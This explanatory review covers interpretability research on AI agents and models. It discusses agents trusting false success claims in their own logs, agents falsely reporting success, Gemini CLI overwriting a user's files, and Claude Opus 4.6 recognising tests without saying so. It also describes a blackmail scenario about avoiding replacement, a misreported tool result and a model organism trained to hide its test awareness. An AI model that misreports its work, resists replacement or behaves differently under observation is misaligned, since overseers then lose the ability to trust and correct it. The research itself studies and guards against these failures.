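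Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95% to 98% of the facts in its test. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Sok and colleagues likewise found that sampled reasoning fixed most of the errors that the correct first token had fixed.

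A more direct approach is to change the activations while the model is answering. Basu and colleagues tried this in their medical experiment, where Qwen 2.5 7B had missed 79 of the 144 dangerous cases. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of labelled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The table gives the best result for each method:

| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost |
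|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress concepts linked to danger | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 features linked to danger to a typical "detected" level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than suppressing random ones, and both did more harm than good. Only steering Qwen at high strength gave a net improvement. At layer 23, it raised the number of dangerous cases detected from 65 to 80. That result may be too favourable, because Basu and colleagues calculated the steering vector from the same 144 cases they used to test it. They also left out the harmless cases, where steering might have caused false alarms.

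The probe's information might still be usable despite these results. The steering vector was the average difference between detected and missed cases, which only partly matched the direction that separated dangerous cases from harmless ones (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction). Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. They would first need to test it on many more real emergencies, since nearly all of their dangerous cases were vignettes.

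The paper also describes a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does, calculated by subtracting the 45% of dangerous cases detected from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These numbers measure different things, since a detection rate depends on the cut-off and an AUROC doesn't.

Part of the gap came from the software used to check the model's answers. It searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search of the same answers raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, or 40 more dangerous cases, compared with a net gain of 15 from the best steering.

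## Agents whose records say a failed step succeeded

The models in the earlier examples answered questions, and only people read their logs. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, also depends on its own log. Before each step, the software around it gives it the goal, a history of what it has done and a description of the current screen or page. If the history contains a mistake, the agent may base its next decision on it.

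*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent whose goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. Its history lists a tap on the Wi-Fi switch, followed by the note "successfully completed: Turn on Wi-Fi". But the tap did nothing, and the current screen shows the switch as "Off". The model that picks the agent's next action gives "stop" a probability of 0.65, so the agent declares the task done. A probe trained on other goals and applied to the same model's activations gives a probability of 0.00 that the step worked.

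The model in this example is a decision model, which gives a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. This is faster and cheaper than having a language model write out its choice. TypeSafe AI released one such model, Jev, in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). When Jev chose the actions of a customer-service agent in *General Decision Models* (2026), the typical task took less time, but fewer tasks succeeded.

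### Five versions of the same moment

To find out which part of the input drives the decision, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues collected 1,235 moments at which one step should complete a task or a required part of it. They made five versions of each, 6,175 in all, with the same goal and the same question:

| Version | Action in the history | Claim of success | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
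| Worked | Yes | No | Wi-Fi on |
| Worked, with claim | Yes | Yes | Wi-Fi on |
| Not tried | No | No | Wi-Fi off |
| Failed | Yes | No | Wi-Fi off |
| Failed, with claim | Yes | Yes | Wi-Fi off |

Let L be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model commits, meaning that it treats the step as done. Three differences then separate the three influences:

- effect of the observation = L(worked) − L(failed)
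- effect of the logged action = L(failed) − L(not tried)
- effect of the claim = L(failed, with claim) − L(failed)

Suppose the model stops with probability 0.10 if nobody has tapped the switch, 0.30 after a failed tap, 0.66 after a failed tap with a claim of success, and 0.315 after a successful tap. The logged tap triples the probability, an effect of 1.10. The claim multiplies it by 2.2, an effect of 0.79. Seeing that Wi-Fi is actually on multiplies it by only 1.05, an effect of 0.05. These probabilities are invented, but the effects are close to the averages for decider-4b, one of the open models in the experiment.

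The cases came from Android phones, ALFWorld and WebShop. The phone cases used text descriptions of real screens from 245 apps, and the failed versions paired the logged action with the screen that preceded it. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, in which a failed command returns "Nothing happens." In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the history listed clicks on the required product options, but the page showed them as unselected. Committing meant declaring the task complete on phones, moving on to the next subgoal in ALFWorld, and buying in WebShop.

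The table gives the results for two of the four models tested in every setting, with each effect converted into a multiple of the probability:

| Model and setting | Commits after a failed step with a claim | Success visible | Action logged | Success claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b, phones | 95% | ×1.05 | ×3.0 | ×2.2 |
| decider-4b, ALFWorld | 90% | ×3.3 | ×13 | ×3.6 |
| decider-4b, WebShop | 100% | ×1.02 | ×41 | ×1.07 |
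| Jev, phones | 88% | ×1.8 | ×10 | ×2.6 |
| Jev, ALFWorld | 95% | ×2.7 | ×82 | ×3.2 |
| Jev, WebShop | 99% | ×1.2 | ×16 | ×1.8 |

In all 12 combinations of model and setting, either the logged action or the claim had a larger average effect than the observation. When a failed step came with a claim of success, the models committed in 53% to 100% of cases. When the claim was present, changing the phone screen from showing failure to showing success had no measurable effect on decider-4b.

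It is reasonable for an agent to trust its history to some extent, since most taps work and a list of screen elements doesn't always show whether a tap worked. This may excuse part of the phone result, but it doesn't justify buying a product when the page shows that the required options are unselected.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote the false claims themselves, so they also checked whether a model would produce such claims on its own. They gave Qwen3.5-9B an Android agent's standard summary instructions, which included "be critical", along with identical screens from before and after a failed action. In 78 of 200 cases (39%), the summary reported success. Three decision models then declared the task complete in 77% to 94% of cases with a false summary, compared with 26% to 48% with an accurate one. Qwen3.5-9B also judged which summaries claimed success, and nobody checked its judgements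 by hand.

The models' reliance on the claim over the screen seems to come from the underlying language model. Two of the decision models derive from Qwen3.5-4B, which already responded far more to the claim (0.51) than to the screen (0.02) before training on decisions. A larger model, Kev-9B, gave the screen slightly more weight than either part of the record, but still stopped after 65% of the failed steps that the record claimed had succeeded.

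### What the activations hold, and what plain text already shows

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes on the open models' activations to predict whether the last step had worked, and tested them on apps, tasks and shopping goals that were not in the training data. The strictest test used only cases whose history claimed success. Successes and failures then contain the same optimistic wording, so only the observation can tell them apart. These were the AUROCs:

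| Setting | Model's own score | Probe | Word counts alone (all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the scores of a text-only baseline that counts words and word pairs. It was perfect in ALFWorld and WebShop, because failures there leave fixed text such as "Nothing happens." The probes were also perfect in those settings, but they found nothing that a phrase search would miss. These results make the models' own scores look worse, because the evidence of failure was plainly visible in the text.

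Only the phone result shows information that a simple text reader misses. On all the phone cases, with and without claims, the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80, while word counts reached 0.59. But the word counts used only the screen text, and "Wi-Fi: Off" means failure only if the goal was to turn Wi-Fi on. The model's activations can combine the screen with the goal. A person or a stronger language model given both texts could do the same, so only a crude reader of the log would miss this information.

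The probe found less in the smallest models. For Kev-0.8B, it outperformed the model's own score by 0.04 across all the phone cases, a difference that could be chance.

### Activation patching, step by step

A probe can't show why the final score neglects the screen. For that, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

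1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat for each layer or component of interest.

If the answer moves towards Paris, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark that the answer depends on. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so this pair can't show which parts of the model handle the language or the type of question.

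The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether the behaviour depends on them. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone has no effect while B is still broken, but breaking A alone destroys the output. If either component is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but breaking A alone has no effect. As with ablation, a patch that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no role.

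The five versions of each moment provide ready-made pairs. To trace the claim, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran decider-4b on a failed step with a claim. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the position where the model reads off its decision with those from the same failed step without the claim. They then calculated how much of the claim's effect this removed:

share = [L(patched) − L(with claim)] / [L(without claim) − L(with claim)]

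If L is −0.4 with the claim, −1.2 without it and −0.6 after patching, the share is −0.2/−0.8, or 25%. That much of the claim's effect has reached the decision position by that layer, and the rest arrives in later layers.

They tested 100 moments per setting. In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 16 did nothing. At layer 24, the share was 60% for the phone screen and 25% for the claim, and in ALFWorld it was 72% for the observation and 21% for the claim. By layer 30, the claim's share had risen to 62% on phones and 46% in ALFWorld. The larger decider-12b, with 48 layers, showed the same order:

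| Layer | Phones: screen | Phones: logged action | Phones: claim | WebShop: page | WebShop: logged clicks | WebShop: claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 23% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 32 | 66% | 42% | 38% | 46% | 10% | 22% |
| 36 | 82% | 68% | 67% | 69% | 32% | 44% |
| 42 | 95% | 85% | 85% | 88% | 63% | 73% |

The observation reaches the decision position first, and the record follows a few layers later. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that the record becomes dominant in the last layers. The percentages alone can't establish that, because each is a share of that input's own total effect. For decider-4b on phones, a quarter of the claim's average effect of 0.80 is 0.20, while 60% of the screen's average effect of 0.05 is 0.03, so the claim may already outweigh the screen at layer 24. This comparison is rough because the patching results include only pairs in which the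 input changed L by more than 0.2, which excludes cases where the screen hardly mattered.

Despite the late arrival, the model seems to look back at the history before layer 20. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues deleted the history's tokens from layer 12 onwards, decider-4b moved on after 26% of failed ALFWorld steps instead of 59%. Deleting them from layer 20 onwards changed nothing. By then the history's influence had probably spread to the tokens after it, including the question and the options.

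*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that patching only part of an activation vector can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the whole vector at one position, which makes this less of a concern. Their result still applies only to the kinds of pairs they compared.

Probes and patching can also point to different layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) used both on an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the model's summary position with over 90% accuracy, but patching that position changed the answer only in the final layers. At the positions of the objects themselves, patching changed the answer in the middle layers, where probes read the count poorly, and had no effect in the final layers, where probes read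 it well. So even if a probe at layer 20 of decider-4b reads the outcome of a step well, intervening at that layer may not correct the decision. On a set of artificial cases, steering raised decider-4b's accuracy on unfinished tasks with a false claim from 0.48 to at most 0.70, while reading the probe gave 0.89.

### Using the probe to block decisions

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the probe to veto some of the agent's actions. If the decision model proposes to stop, move on or buy, but the probe's estimate of the chance that the last step worked is below a threshold, the agent takes the next best option instead. The probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so the check adds at most 2% to the response time.

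They tried it on running agents, making 30% of the relevant actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop. In a text simulation of a phone, 40% of first attempts failed. These were the percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Random vetoes, about as frequent as the probe's | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| Ask the decision model if the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
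| Probe trained on the five-version cases | not tested | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| Probe trained on states from the same environment | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |

The best version of the probe helped in every setting. In ALFWorld, however, the row of random vetoes shows that most of the 18.7-point improvement came from retrying more often, and the probe's lead over random vetoes could be due to chance. In WebShop, random vetoes made results worse, so the choice of which purchases to block mattered.

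Asking the decision model directly worked just as well in the first two settings, with no access to activations. It failed in WebShop.

The fourth row shows that laboratory results may not carry over to a running agent. The probe separated good purchases from bad ones almost perfectly on the artificial WebShop cases, but in the running agent it blocked 95% of purchases, and success fell below the level with no veto. The live histories contained a written thought at every step and followed different sequences of pages, so the activations differed from those in the artificial cases. Retraining on 480 states from the agent's own runs fixed this. Similarly, a probe trained on artificial template phone screens reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on real ones.

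Retraining the decision model had a similar limit. After training on phone cases, decider-4b stopped after 47% of failed steps with a claim, down from 91%, but it did no better in ALFWorld or WebShop. Removing the history from the input isn't a good remedy either, because the model needs the history to track progress. Without it, decider-4b rejected 93% of the phone tasks that were complete.

### Checking the log against the world

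If the log of the Wi-Fi task stored only the agent's history and decisions, it would contain a tap, a note that the tap succeeded and a decision to stop, all consistent with one another. But the agent decided to stop because of the note, so the decision doesn't confirm it. The error began when the software recorded the tap's intended effect as its actual effect.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI tried to create a directory, failed, and carried on as if the directory existed. It then tried to move a user's files there, which overwrote all but one of them.

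Doubts can also disappear as a record passes from one model to another. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that a summary could drop the label "unverified" from a claim that someone had authorised an action, and that a monitoring model was then more likely to approve the action.

Agents often report success on tasks they failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the database. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of failures in simulated airline service and 48% in retail. The share was 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could also check the result, though telecom may differ from the other two in other ways.

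Other language models could not reliably tell false successes from real ones, even with the full record. The best of the five Advani tested reached an AUROC of 0.64. They tended to classify a run as a success when its closing message was confident, even when Advani gave them the complete task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, but at best 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The five language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's best models.

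Newer agents can make the opposite mistake. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required telecom support agents to label each message with the stage the task had reached. Excluding formatting errors, GPT-6 Astra's labels were all correct in the middle of a task, but only 48% were correct once the task was complete. The wrong labels all named an earlier stage, so a log of the labels would show some finished work as unfinished.

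Even a log that keeps every tool result can mislead, because a result may be wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail in different ways while six models worked on multi-step tasks. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. Instructing the models to check each result made no difference. Someone reading the log would see the same plausible value that the model saw.

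Who wrote the record also matters. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding-agent sessions in which the surrounding software had recorded every tool call. The agents' closing summaries mentioned about one in eleven actions. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than what it had done.

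The most direct check is to compare the log with the state of the environment. An investigator can read the phone's Wi-Fi setting, query the airline's database or list the files on the disk without access to the model's activations. The check requires someone to define success for each task and to record the environment's state before later actions change it.

The comparison can also be inconclusive. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose cryptographically signed log lists three emails to outside recipients. The signature is valid, but the mail gateway's own log shows four such emails from the agent's account. The two logs are not enough to determine whether the agent sent the fourth without logging it, the agent's log lost the entry, or a person with access to the account sent it.

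## Claude Opus 4.6 recognising tests without saying so

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". No outside record shows whether it happened, whereas an investigator can check an agent's claim about Wi-Fi by looking at the phone. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, and the prediction can fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

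To check whether a model recognises a test, developers usually have another language model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses recognition that the model never puts into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone who relied on the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

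Asking the model afterwards also has a weakness, because the question may lead it to put together clues that it had not combined during the task. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) therefore tried to read the recognition from the model's activations. They used the method in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release.

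### From an activation to text and back

A probe answers one question that a researcher chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, writes a free description of an activation, so it can turn up something that nobody thought to ask about. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study, and works as follows:

1. Researchers take the activation at one layer and one token position, and scale it to length 1.
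2. The verbalizer receives this vector in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets of text about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and produces a vector.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring the new vector closer to the original.

The quantity that training reduces is the squared reconstruction error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

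Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50, and the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Plain copies of the model can't do this at first because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 summarised snippets of text. They trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they studied, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting style kept the text in readable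 English.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss compares two vectors. It doesn't measure whether the text is true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it doesn't require the text to be readable either.

Suppose an activation comes from a multiple-choice chemistry question. The verbalizer could write "the model suspects a test" or "the text looks like an exam". If the reconstructor turns both phrases into nearly the same vector, both earn nearly the same reward, even if only one is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their criticism on the point that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

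There is some experimental support for this. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one released NLA to test which of several accounts best fitted an activation. The NLA's own account ranked above accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same account with one claim made false, the original ranked higher only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

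The warm start is another possible source of error. Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

Still, the descriptions carry information that affects the output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally completes the couplet with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld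 accept this result, but point out that the evidence came from the steering. A good reconstruction score alone would not have shown what the activation was for.

Natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions can also contain information that the model fails to give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document itself.

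### What the method found in sixteen evaluations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to transcripts of Opus 4.6 from seven alignment evaluations, which test for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and nine capability evaluations. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading every position was impractical. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and another language model graded the 50 descriptions. If any description referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness.

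The grader had to separate references to a test from mere descriptions of the task, as in these excerpts:

| Evaluation | Counted as awareness | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format" |
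| Blackmail scenario | "this is a safety evaluation context" | "2024-era AI assistant reasoning through tool availability" |

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. But the examples show that the category is broad, since recognising the format of a well-known benchmark counts just as much as recognising a safety test.

The measured rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in any transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The model never mentioned a test in the destructive-actions evaluation. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from users who had allowed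 Anthropic to train on their data.

Someone reading the transcripts of the destructive-coding test would therefore have found no sign that Opus 4.6 treated the situation as anything other than real work.

Because one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, small grading errors could add up. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of transcripts in which the model was unaware of being tested. Fewer than 1% of real conversations were flagged, which allows at most about one false alarm in 5,000 descriptions and so rules out an error rate near 3% for ordinary chats.

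The comparison with coding work is less secure. Two of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this 4% as an approximate noise level, so they set the threshold at 5%. However, two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%, so a reading just above 5% is weak evidence. The 26% on SWE-bench is much stronger evidence.

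In one evaluation, the method detected awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it in writing. In this blackmail scenario, the model could threaten an engineer to avoid being replaced. It was the only evaluation where more than 5% of transcripts contained a written remark about a test. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the remarks made up a small part of them. If signs of awareness were present at 1% of the tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss them all about 60% of the time.

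Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also read tokens right next to the written remarks, and the descriptions there showed no sign of test awareness either, so sampling doesn't fully explain the omissions. An NLA reading that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

### Three checks on the measurement

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely, and checked whether the measured rate rose or fell as expected.

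They compared evaluations with real use as one such check, and the rates were generally higher on evaluations. The two kinds of transcript also differ in many other ways, including subject, layout and length.

The researchers also steered the model using vectors computed from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was under test and a matched prompt without that statement. They added or subtracted these vectors at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vectors raised the measured rate and subtracting them lowered it. Part of the increase is expected, because the NLA reads a layer to which the researchers have just added a test-related vector. The decrease is more informative, because subtraction reduced readings that were already there.

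The audit had separately tried subtraction on nine alignment evaluations. In three, both the measured and the written awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. The other six showed almost no awareness by either measure, even without steering.

For the remaining check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. In one GPQA question, the model had to identify an unknown compound from four lettered options. The new version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized" and mentioned the four candidates in passing. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

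Šekrst and Geld object that a different signal could pass all three checks. If the activation represented only that a prompt looks artificial or is laid out like a benchmark, it would also be stronger on evaluations, shift under this kind of steering, and weaken when someone rewrites an exam question as a chat message. The checks are good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use, but they don't show whether it represents "I am in a test".

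The rates also depend on the number of tokens described per transcript, so a rate of 26% does not mean that Opus 4.6 put the chance of a test at 26%. If descriptions of different tokens were independent and about 0.6% of them indicated that the model recognised a test, the rate would be about 26% with 50 tokens per transcript, 6% with 10 and 70% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

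### What the descriptions get wrong

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are plausible but false details. Researchers can measure this for claims about the input by comparing them with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to make this comparison for Opus 4.6's NLA.

The descriptions were right about the general subject more often than about the specifics. For a passage about Korean history, a description might correctly identify the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions. Invented quotations were also common. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage.

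Invented details can persist because they may still help the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a passage about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but together they convey that the text reveals someone's real name, and the invented surnames resemble the true one in spelling.

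Lek and colleagues also measured how common the problem is in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the passage or had no support in it. But a different language model, given only the description, could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. So a description can be very informative overall even when most of its claims are unreliable.

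Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did the same throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague. Lek and colleagues limited the growth of false claims by having the reconstructor learn which activations were compatible with a description, instead of predicting a single one.

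Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the description of the last token in a passage with those of the tokens just before it, and found that claims which recurred were more likely to be true. The verbalizer writes each description separately from a different activation, so a detail it makes up once is unlikely to recur by chance, whereas the subject of a passage affects the activations at many positions. Repetition doesn't rule out a bias that affects every description, such as one learned in the warm start.

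The evaluation-awareness measure does not use this safeguard, since a single mention in 50 descriptions is enough to count. The evidence for it is the difference between groups of transcripts, so it is more credible as a comparison between evaluations than as a finding about any one transcript.

### Checking a reading: the tool that returned 492

These accuracy tests all concern claims about the input. Auditors care most about claims about what the model is doing internally, which are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating such claims as hypotheses and testing them with another method, as they did in one case from the audit of Opus 4.6.

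A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

A log that included the tool's output would show that the tool returned 492 and the model then reported 491. A reader could see that the model had misreported the result, but not whether it had overlooked the output, distrusted it or tried to deceive the user.

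According to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to that answer. Words about deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that moment and had not planned to deceive.

The researchers tested the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each of a model's internal features contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the problem. The model's answer drew on both the earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result.

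The graph confirms where the number came from, which independently supports the part of the description about arithmetic. It does not show whether the model meant to mislead anyone, because a feature for the digits 91 would contribute in the same way whether or not the misreport was deliberate. The only evidence for deception is still the timing of a few words.

### What probes add

Probes for evaluation awareness are older than NLAs and take much less compute to run. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained them on Llama-3.3-70B. Their main probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified 37%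 of the prompts in one set as test-like, and between 81% and 100% in the others.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that its probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model tested, which a random probe did not match. But the probe may be responding to something that usually comes with a test, such as numbered options.

Several experiments suggest that much of the signal probes detect comes from the prompt's layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used rewritten prompts to separate layout from context in Llama-3.1-8B, and warns that a probe's accuracy may reflect layout alone. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a direction that was built to carry no information about evaluation but still recovered much of the scores published in earlier studies. Neither result shows that models fail to represent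 tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a probe can pick up a genuine signal for context if its training examples include each layout in both tests and real use.

All these studies label a prompt by where it came from, which doesn't establish whether the model recognised it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a label for each response by training a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tested three kinds of detector, which they had built on the original model so that none of them had information about the symbol. The table gives the best version of each, reading the activations just before the model began to reason:

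| Detector | Median AUROC over four datasets |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens (converts an activation into scores for words) | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about an activation) | 0.632 |

On one of the four datasets, all three performed close to chance. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA, but an activation oracle is a similar method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these oracles' answers can change with the wording of the question.

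One of the probes had a median AUROC of 0.485 as a detector, no better than chance. But when Donnelly and colleagues steered the model along the same direction, the symbol appeared in 40.8% of answers to a set of harmful requests, up from 5.0%. Steering the other way reduced the rate to 0.2%. A direction can therefore affect whether the model behaves as if it is being tested without showing which prompts the model recognises as tests when it isn't steered.

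Other model organisms show that a model can keep behaving differently in tests even when its written reasoning doesn't mention them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two coding models that had learned to use type hints more often in tests than in real use. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data a piece of Python code handles. The researchers resampled the written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A version of Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often. Probes trained only on non-coding examples could still distinguish tests from real use in these responses, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

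In an earlier experiment on a similar model, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua found a difference in type hints even with reasoning turned off (*Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*). The model sometimes reasoned anyway, and they had to discard 17% of those answers. Researchers had planted the behaviour in both experiments. The results show that a model can recognise a test and act on that without saying so, but not how often Claude does.

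### Does a "test" signal amount to a belief?

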